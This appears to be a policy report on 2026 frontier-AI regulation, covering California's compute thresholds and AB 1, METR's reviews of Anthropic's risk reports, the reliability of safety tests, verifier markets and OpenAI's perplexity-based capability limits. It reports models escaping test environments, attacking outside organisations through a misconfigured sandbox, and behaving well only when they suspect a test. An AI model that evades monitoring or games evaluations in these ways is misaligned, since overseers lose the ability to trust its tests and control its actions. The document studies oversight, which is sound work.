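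SB 53 does not require transparency reports to state how much compute was used in training. If outsiders usually overestimate that figure, they will tend to assume that the law covers models it does not. The state could also misinterpret a lack of incident reports from a company, because it cannot tell whether the company has had no incidents or has had them only with models outside the law's definition.

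AB 1 would lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, the same number that the EU uses. How long this would help depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a threshold that still covers that ability after *t* years is

10²⁶ / *g*^*t*.

A tenfold cut therefore offsets 1/log₁₀ *g* years of progress. The last column below gives the January 2028 equivalent of SB 53's original threshold. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect that month, about 2.25 years after Newsom signed SB 53. The values of *g* are illustrative.

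| Yearly fall in computation needed | Progress that a tenfold cut offsets | Equivalent of the 2025 line in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 8.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |

If the computation needed for a given capability halves each year, a threshold of 10²⁵ would be somewhat stricter than the original when it took effect. If the computation needed falls threefold each year, the new threshold would already be slightly too high, and if it falls sixfold, more than five times too high. The Legislature could shorten the wait by making the bill an urgency measure, which needs a two-thirds vote and takes effect at once, but it would still have to change the number again.

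Whether a threshold should follow a fixed level of ability or the moving frontier is a policy choice, as in the EU, but here both approaches lead to the same conclusion. SB 53's findings call for legislation that tracks the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it. A threshold that misses frontier models is too high for that purpose, whether or not it should also cover older models.

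### Whether the evidence moved the number

The public record does not show that evidence about training compute prompted the lower threshold. Kaplan's article appeared only three days before the bill, too late to have shaped it, although the drafters could have known of the trend from other sources. The 2025 expert report had already warned against relying on training compute alone.

The stated reasons refer to the summer's incidents. The Governor of California's announcement of *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* bases its case on escaped models and recursive self-improvement, and mentions no compute threshold. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary of AB 1, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), starts with the Hugging Face attack and the doubt over whether OpenAI had to report it, but does not explain the change in the compute threshold to 10²⁵.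 Mowshowitz's commentary on the bill's text, *RTFB* (2026), says that AB 1 carries out the state report's recommendations and in places goes further.

The drafters most likely changed the number to cover more companies. The state report's call for baseline standards for all developers would support this explanation, and matching the EU's number may have been convenient. SB 53 created a yearly step for the technology department to advise on such changes, but that advice can't have prompted this one unless it came early. The new number may well be better, but the reasons that the bill's supporters have published include no method for deciding when to change it again.

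The department could ask developers each year, in confidence, for the training compute of their most capable models, and publish the lowest figure among those that meet a stated score on a capability test. The Legislature could then compare that figure with the threshold and see at once when the threshold was out of date. Elected representatives would still decide whether to change it.

### What AB 1 would add

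AB 1's other changes respond more directly to what went wrong in 2026.

| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Incident report | Within 15 days | Within 24 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within one hour |
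| Escapes like those of summer 2026 | Unclear or outside the duty | Reportable |
| Outside scrutiny | Developer describes its own arrangements | Evaluators whom the state assigns to large developers |
| Emergency powers | None over the model | Orders to suspend training, use or release |

The new test for a large developer closes a gap unrelated to incidents. A well-funded laboratory can train a powerful model before it sells anything, so revenue is a poor measure of what it can build. Research spending is a better measure, though a company has some freedom in what it labels as frontier research.

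A report filed within a day can be incomplete or wrong. The company may know, for example, that an agent reached an outside system but not how. SB 53 already reduces this problem by letting developers amend their reports. In 2025 NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting deadline, but when an AI agent may still be active on other people's computers, an incomplete warning within a day is more useful than a full account two weeks later.

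The embedded evaluators would be the largest change. Under SB 53, a developer describes in its framework how it uses outside assessors and reports the extent of their involvement in its transparency report. Under AB 1, the state would assign independent evaluators to work inside each large developer. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, notes that the bill would also extend the state's rules to model development. Developers would have to assess catastrophic risk before using a model inside the company, where a dangerous model may operate for months before the public sees it.

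Evaluators inside the company could notice problems that never become reportable incidents, such as a monitoring system that often fails but has not yet failed when it was needed. The state would assign the evaluators, so a company could not choose a lenient firm. Evaluators might still grow sympathetic to the people they work beside, but rotating them would help. Finding enough evaluators would be harder, because California would be recruiting from the same small group of specialists as the EU and the AI companies.

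The emergency power would go to the California Office of Emergency Services, which also receives incident reports. According to Bauer-Kahan's summary, the office could issue orders to contain a critical safety incident or to make a developer disclose information about one. Newsweek reports that these orders could suspend a model's training, use or release. This would connect a report to an action for the first time in California and give the state a clearer basis for intervening than the federal government had in the case of Fable 5. The quality of the orders would depend on whether the office, which usually coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, could judge a technical report within hours.

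AB 1 would therefore also establish a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center. If the center hires staff who can reproduce a developer's tests, it could address the lack of evaluation capacity that the Carnegie report identified. Without such staff, the state could stop a model but would still depend on the developer to tell it when to do so.

The bill has strong backing. The Attorney General is a co-sponsor, the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author, and Mowshowitz cites several OpenAI employees who personally support it. Mowshowitz also endorses it, assuming legislators will fix its technical problems. Some critics will probably call it regulatory capture, on the grounds that only rich companies can afford heavy compliance. Mowshowitz replies that the meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories, so the bill would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This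 reply is convincing for small companies far from the frontier, but less so for a challenger that has just passed $100 million in research spending, because a team of evaluators would be a much larger burden for it than for Google. A companion bill, SB 27, would go further and let the state limit the pace of development.

AB 1 would improve the evidence and speed up the emergency response, but it would not necessarily make the statute easier to revise. If the Legislature wanted to update the definitions sooner in response to new evidence, it could require itself to vote on the technology department's advice by a fixed date, or restore the limited power to adjust the threshold, a power it removed in 2025.

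### New York and Illinois

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*, and two have followed it. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. The act originally differed considerably from California's law, but an amendment in March 2026 aligned it with SB 53, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. New York kept a shorter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, and added an oversight office. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, the first law in the United States to require independent audits of developers' safety practices.

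Dunne (2026), in a commentary for George Washington University, argues that the three laws look intentionally coordinated, with common definitions and a different contribution from each state. This is much easier for companies than three unrelated laws, and it lets regulators see whether Illinois's auditors find problems that developers leave out of their own reports in California.

Sharing definitions also means that a compute threshold set too high in California is too high in the other two states. AB 1 would correct it only in California, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be subject to state-assigned evaluators there but fall below the threshold elsewhere. The gap might not last, since New York took only about three months to align its law with California's. But New York's governor had made that amendment a condition of signing the original bill, and no such condition would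 apply to a future change. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* notes that only a few companies and models may currently meet the thresholds, so a small error in the number can exempt a large part of the frontier.

### What federal pre-emption would do

Congress could stop this process by pre-emption, passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Federal officials have actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would create a federal framework and block for three years any state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. No member had formally introduced it by early December 2026. Newsweek notes that the draft could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements for testing and controlling development.

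There is a reasonable case for a single national law. Developers offer the same model in every state, and training a separate version for each would be impractical. The federal government also has classified intelligence and testing expertise that no state can match. California applies similar logic within its borders, since SB 53 bars cities and counties from making new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

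The effect on California would depend on how courts read "development". The rules most at risk would be those on safety frameworks, assessments before internal use and embedded evaluators, because they all concern how a company builds its models. A duty to report incidents involving models already on sale might survive, but many of the incidents that prompted AB 1 happened during tests. California could then receive reports about released products but not about the stage at which models have most often escaped. The yearly advice on definitions would formally continue, but the Legislature would have little left to change.

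Three years is also a long time to suspend revision. If Congress copied SB 53 into federal law, including its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the states could not correct that threshold, which already misses leading models. ARI's complaint about the lack of minimum standards would then apply nationally. Giving a federal agency the power to update the threshold would largely remove the objection to suspending revision, and the agency might act faster than a state legislature that has to pass a new bill each time.

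SB 53 offers a less drastic way to avoid duplication by letting the emergency services office accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt the state's framework or use it as a floor that states could add to. A floor would preserve California's ability to respond to the next incident, though rules would vary somewhat between states. The discussion draft would give developers more certainty for three years, but if the federal framework did not require equivalent reports, Congress would have less evidence for deciding what should follow.

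## Outside reviews of developers' safety claims and proposals to give them legal force

California's AB 1 would let the state assign evaluators to the largest AI developers. Outsiders who review a developer's safety claims now work mostly on terms the developer has agreed to. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low. METR agreed, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, but it considered the company's evidence inadequate.

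A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Anthropic estimates the danger in periodic risk reports. The August 2026 edition covers February to July and raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. The case that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes for this rating includes three claims that matter most here:

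- The models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing.
- It is very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that affects all its behaviour and that Anthropic has failed to notice.
- If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic's controls would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

### What METR could see and what it concluded

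Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed no conclusions before publication.

The reviewers' best guess agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. A model that cannot cause a catastrophe unnoticed is unlikely to cause one at all, whatever its goals, so a reviewer can accept Anthropic's conclusion without trusting the rest of its argument.

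METR did not trust much of the rest. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good reason to let outsiders read the internal version. But METR depended on Anthropic's own account, so it was unlikely to find a weakness the company had overlooked.

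A simple calculation shows why limited capability is a temporary reason for reassurance. The chance of a catastrophe is roughly the chance that the model is misaligned, times the chance that a misaligned model is capable enough, times the chance that the controls then fail. With invented figures of 10%, 1% and 50%, that is

0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

If the next model has a 30% chance of being capable enough, the result is 1.5%, or 30 times higher, even though the alignment and controls are no worse. A rule that relied on METR's agreement should therefore require a new review as soon as a developer has a substantially more capable model.

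METR has relied on similar reasons before. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on limited capabilities. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, based its confidence partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, but accepted the conclusion on other evidence. A regulator that recorded only whether the reviewer agreed would have missed these criticisms.

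### What changed afterwards

Anthropic gave METR much better access at about the same time, but not because of the October review. The company had promised stronger outside assessment in September and announced the new arrangement on 15 October, five days before the review appeared. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools.

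| | October review | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| What METR sees | The internal risk report | Much of what an employee can see |
| Can Anthropic block publication? | Yes, but it did not | No |
| Can Anthropic redact the text? | Yes, but it did not | Yes, if the information is not public |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that removing the veto matters because a company can no longer suppress an unwelcome conclusion. The company can still hide the reasons for that conclusion by redacting them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and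 whether its findings depended on the redacted material, but outsiders could not check those findings.

This affected a figure that regulators would want to know. Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate but did not show how close it was to two.

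METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets such thresholds itself and, according to its August report, had updated the one for automated AI research since the previous report. If a law attached duties to a threshold like this, the developer should not alone decide where to set it and whether a model has crossed it.

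Anthropic also discovered an incident while preparing material for METR. In July it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found the three attacks on outside organisations that it disclosed that month. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff gathering the files in August found more transcripts, which contained a fourth case, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The prospect of an outside review thus improved Anthropic's own measurements before the reviewers had published anything.

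At OpenAI, the company extended monitoring to more of its training after METR and Redwood Research, another research group, tested its internal monitoring.

Companies made all these changes voluntarily. No law required Anthropic to answer METR's criticisms. The published reasons for AB 1 concern the models that escaped in the summer, so there is no sign that METR's review prompted the bill. Anthropic's own policy does little to compel it either. The campaigner Nathan Calvin objects that the latest version dropped commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Flexibility helps when a commitment turns out to be badly designed, but it also allows the company to change nothing after an unfavourable review.

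### Why a passed test can mislead

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test can pass repeatedly and still act differently in use. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August report, warning that test awareness may be more common, and its models' covert capabilities stronger, than it believes. This was also METR's (2026) main disagreement with the company in March, because test awareness could weaken the tests that Anthropic used to show that Opus 4.6 was aligned.

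A model can also be wrong about being in a test. In the four incidents Anthropic found, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Testers therefore need to know what a model does both when it believes nothing is at stake and when it believes its actions are real.

The other main difficulty is drawing out everything a model can do. Testers with too little time, the wrong tools or poor instructions may record a failure on a task the model could have completed with better help. The tasks can also be too easy, as AISI's longest cybersecurity tasks were for Claude Mythos Preview.

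In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved. METR concluded that these tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend and partly because of information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten working days of access and relied mainly on evidence from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. These methods were reasonable for a quick judgement, but they provide weak grounds for a legal finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

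A developer can misjudge its safeguards too. According to the commentary on its August report, Anthropic had to raise an earlier rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. A rule that reduced other protections because of the earlier, lower rating would have relied on false information for much of that time.

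### What a pass or a fail is worth

The more often a test is wrong, the less its result should change a regulator's view. Suppose that 5% of new models are dangerous in a particular way, and that the test wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. Of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. The table uses invented numbers to compare a good test with a poor one.

| | Test catches 80% of dangerous models | Test catches 30% |
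|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that fail | 40 | 15 |
| Dangerous models that pass | 10 | 35 |
| Safe models that fail | 95 | 95 |
| Safe models that pass | 855 | 855 |
| **Chance of danger after a pass** | 10 of 865, about 1.2% | 35 of 890, about 3.9% |
| **Chance of danger after a fail** | 40 of 135, about 30% | 15 of 110, about 14% |

This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. If *p* is the chance of danger before the test, *s* the share of dangerous models it catches and *f* the share of safe models it wrongly fails, the chance of danger after a pass is

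*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

A pass on the poor test lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 5% to 3.9%. If a rule let a developer switch off its monitoring after such a pass, the public would lose a protection and gain very little evidence that the model is safe. The regulator would also struggle to tell which of the two tests it had, because nobody knows in advance which models are dangerous.

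Researchers can measure how well testers detect misbehavior by deliberately training some models to misbehave and counting how many the testers catch. In its report, Anthropic already cites its experience with deliberately adversarial training as evidence that it would notice severe misalignment. But planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, so the measured share is probably too high.

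Repeating a test helps only if its errors are independent. If they are, passing the good test a second time would lower the chance that the model is dangerous from 1.2% to about 0.3%. But a model that recognised the test the first time will probably recognise it again, in which case the second pass adds almost nothing. A rule that loosens requirements after good results should therefore require different kinds of evidence, such as tests by another team and records of real use. The looser requirements should also expire when the developer changes the model.

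A model that fails the good test is six times as likely to be dangerous as it was before the test, but about 70% of the models that fail are safe, so a permanent ban after one fail would usually block a safe model. A short restriction followed by a second, independent test makes more sense, because the chance of danger would rise to about 77% if the model failed again and fall to about 9% if it passed. A jailbreak that anyone can reproduce leaves much less doubt, so the regulator only has to judge how serious it is.

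A rule that loosens when a test is passed also gives the developer a reason to prefer a test that misses many problems, so who runs the test matters as much as which test is used.

### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a market for this kind of checking in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). It would work as follows:

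1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve that outcome.
3. Companies must buy regulatory services from one of them, but may choose which.
4. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, checks that its clients meet them and updates them as it learns.
5. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of a private regulator that performs badly.

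Clark and Hadfield illustrated the idea with commercial drones and the danger of adversarial attacks, in which someone designs an input to make an AI model misinterpret it. Later proposals often use the term "independent verification organisations" for bodies that assess AI systems without necessarily having all the powers of a private regulator.

The main attraction is speed. If testers find a new jailbreak on Monday, a verifier could add it to all its clients' tests by the end of the week without any change to the outcome the law requires. Legislators would decide how much risk is acceptable and leave the method to people who work with the technology every day. Companies would know their legal goal well in advance but would be less certain about next month's tests. The new test would also protect only that verifier's clients unless the law required verifiers to share what they learn.

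The proposal depends on the government being able to measure the outcome. This is feasible for drones, because enough of them fly for an accident rate to mean something. Catastrophes from frontier models are much too rare. Suppose a verifier's clients ran 100 models for a year, and each had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none occurred would still be

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so about one in twenty such dangerous groups would have a perfect record. The government would have to judge verifiers on something more frequent, such as the near misses they overlook or the planted faults they catch.

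### What happened to SB 813

California came closest to creating such a market with SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney. The original bill would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify AI models and applications. Developers of certified products would have gained civil immunity for harm those products caused, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2025 analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)*. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". Another early version would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813*.

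Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the bill as a predictable framework based on cooperation rather than heavy-handed regulation, though it warned lawmakers to be careful about who would do the certifying. The shield was meant to encourage developers to take part, but it would also have made it harder for an injured person to win compensation when the certifier had made a mistake. With the poor test in the example, 35 of every 50 dangerous models would have received the shield.

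The Legislature dropped the shield. Later drafts would have created a state commission to develop standards for assessing AI systems. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined a version that covered audits of both legal compliance and compliance with an "advanced safety standard." The final text includes neither the commission nor the advanced standard.

The Assembly passed the final bill by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and the Senate agreed the same day with no votes against. McNerney said California had to take the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so", in a statement carried by MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026). Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September. The table compares Clark and Hadfield's design with the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813*.

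| Regulatory market | SB 813 as signed |
|---|---|
| Government sets outcomes | Sets criteria for verifiers, but no safety outcome for AI systems |
| Government licenses verifiers | The Government Operations Agency designates them, under criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| Companies must use one | No duty to hire a verifier or undergo an audit |
| Verifiers update their own standards | Each proposes its own benchmarks and methods and summarises them in a yearly report |
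| Government can withdraw a licence | The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation |

California has therefore created a licence for verifiers but does not require anyone to hire them. A company might still hire one to reassure customers or to prepare for a lawsuit, because a court may treat an audit under a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This approach is more cautious than the original shield, but gives developers much less reason to take part.

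The law does little to ensure that audit findings change the rules. The agency must regularly review its criteria and update them for new technology and emerging best practice, but the law sets no interval. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the Legislature. Earlier drafts would have required verifiers to report each year on whether existing evaluation resources and safety measures were adequate. In the final version, the yearly report covers only the verifier's own methods, funding, governance and application details. The law does not require a verifier to tell the state about a serious weakness, even if it finds the same one in several companies' models.

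The reports will also arrive late. The duty to report begins at least 12 months after designation, so if the agency takes until the deadline to finish its criteria, no verifier will have to report before January 2029.

In April 2026, Virginia's governor signed a law that requires a legislative commission to examine whether the state should create a framework for independent verification organizations, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org*. The commission's recommendations are due by 1 November, according to the legislative tracker PRIA.

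### Capture, lenient verifiers and scarce experts

Private verifiers depend on the industry for income, information and often future jobs, so critics expect them to become too friendly towards it. Gyges (2026) makes this criticism of METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic and that the company can withdraw whatever authority METR has there. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that accounting rules would generally bar an auditor from examining someone they had lived with or dated.

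Supporters can reply that a licence lets the state set and enforce conditions that a private agreement lacks. SB 813 allows a developer to pay its verifier at market rates but bans payments that depend on the result. It also requires the verifier to manage its conflicts of interest and reach its conclusions free of the developer's control. Anthropic's veto over the October review would be hard to reconcile with that last condition, while the new arrangement fits it better. But a verifier that wants the same client next year has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result. A stronger safeguard would have developers pay into a common fund and the state choose the verifier, as AB 1 would do for its embedded evaluators.

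If companies choose their own verifiers, they can shop around for a lenient one. A certificate looks the same whether the test detects 80% of dangerous models or 30%, and the worse test is likely to be cheaper and quicker. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that sold mortgage securities paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere.

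To address this, Clark and Hadfield propose that the government regulate the verifiers and be able to withdraw their licences. This works only if the government identifies the lenient ones. It could retest a random sample of the models each verifier had passed, and publish how many planted faults each verifier caught. It could also require a company that changes verifier to explain why and to share the old verifier's findings with the new one. SB 813 also reduces the problem because its certificate gives no immunity, so companies have less reason to shop for a lenient verifier. If California later makes audits compulsory or restores some legal protection, it will need these checks much more.

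A shortage of expertise may be the biggest constraint. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, which would add to the competition for the specialists that AB 1 needs. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, stresses that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

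A market could help by paying more than governments do and by giving new organisations a reason to train people. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators alongside METR, which suggests that the supply can grow. SB 813 also directs the agency to let companies reuse audits written for similar requirements elsewhere, where practicable, so one thorough review could meet the requirements of several governments. Training enough specialists will still take years. In the meantime, regulators could assign the best teams to the few most capable models and leave routine checks to less experienced teams. Licensing many weak verifiers instead would produce more certificates without making the models much safer.

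## Proposed limits on AI capability that move as safeguards are shown to work

METR found Anthropic's evidence on misalignment inadequate in October 2026, but Anthropic remained free to train a more capable model. On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that no developer pass a limit until it has shown that its safeguards are good enough. A week later a California state senator introduced SB 27, a bill that would let the state limit the pace of AI development.

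### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on AI capability that loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. It would keep some limit even if alignment research succeeded, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

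The argument for a shared limit is that a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, whereas an agreed limit would hold all of them back at the same point. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the company says the pause had "a real competitive cost".

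The post leaves much of the rule unwritten.

| Question | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| What would the limit measure? | Perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, is the suggested yardstick |
| Where is the first limit? | No figure |
| Who sets it? | AI developers agree on it, but society must decide how far AI should exceed people |
| What must a developer show? | Sufficient safeguards. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do |
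| Who judges the evidence? | Not stated |
| What if the evidence falls short? | The developer stays below the threshold |
| What if a developer crosses it anyway? | Not stated |

OpenAI has suggested where others could settle these questions. Altman said the discussion of perplexity could advance the accord that AI companies reached with the White House in September. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from the same month, calls for a way to combine national and international standards, with common measurements. But in an earlier essay, *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI said that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI and admitted that it did not know how to design a mechanism for doing so. The November post does not propose such a mechanism either.

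In *People must remain in control of the future*, the educator Stephen Downes (2026) more bluntly calls the two principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair if each company decides for itself when its safeguards are sufficient, because it could then lift any limit whenever it wanted. The criticism would be much less fair if an outside body decided and the limit stayed in place until then.

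### How perplexity works

Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed using this metric to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. He made the proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which also published OpenAI's own scores.

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. To score it, testers show it text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, it is

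exp[−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*].

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. In base 2, the negative logarithms are 1, 2, 1 and 2 bits, which average 1.5. The perplexity is 2^1.5, or about 2.83, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Any base gives the same perplexity, as long as the logarithm and the exponentiation both use it. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the average negative logarithm, which they call log-perplexity or loss, and a lower loss means a better predictor.

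Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress on this kind of prediction. He expects further surprising abilities, including transformative ones, as log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, scored about 0.904. If these figures are natural logarithms, perplexity would fall from about 2.5 to about 2.0.

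He also expects the main methods of auditing alignment to work less well at that level, and models to become more aware of being tested. He therefore wants developers to commit to not crossing a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

Perplexity has some advantages over a compute threshold as a basis for rules. It measures what training achieved rather than how much computation went in, so a developer cannot avoid the limit by using a more efficient algorithm to train a stronger model. Researchers can also forecast loss from much smaller training runs, so a developer would usually know before starting an expensive run whether it would break the limit. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has also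 remained useful while many benchmarks have become too easy.

The loss does not show what a model can do. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which value. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where danger begins. Because part of any text is unpredictable, nobody knows how low the loss can go, so it is also hard to say how much progress a given limit would prevent.

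### Comparing scores between companies

Developers divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. In the example, the model assigned the whole text a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/64, or 6 bits. Suppose another company's model assigns the same text the same probability but splits it into six tokens. Its average is 1 bit per token and its perplexity is 2, although it predicts the text no better than the first model.

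This matters because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that the company had made no specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was easy. They are right about the adjustment, since a regulator could divide the 6 bits by the number of characters instead.

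The companies would also need to score their models on the same text, which would have to stay out of everyone's training data. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could assemble such a dataset fairly easily. Until someone does, the same numerical limit would mean something different at each company.

### Anthropic's objections

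Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with an article that included the company's loss curve and its training compute. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool and wants to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but he sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. The most important is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results on tasks such as writing code.

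The table shows his figures as summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column is an index of overall capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
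| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the capability index, though the two models' losses were nearly the same. A rule banning any model with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5.

OpenAI's curve supports the objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training. The loss then dropped sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so a limit would have more effect now than in 2024. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

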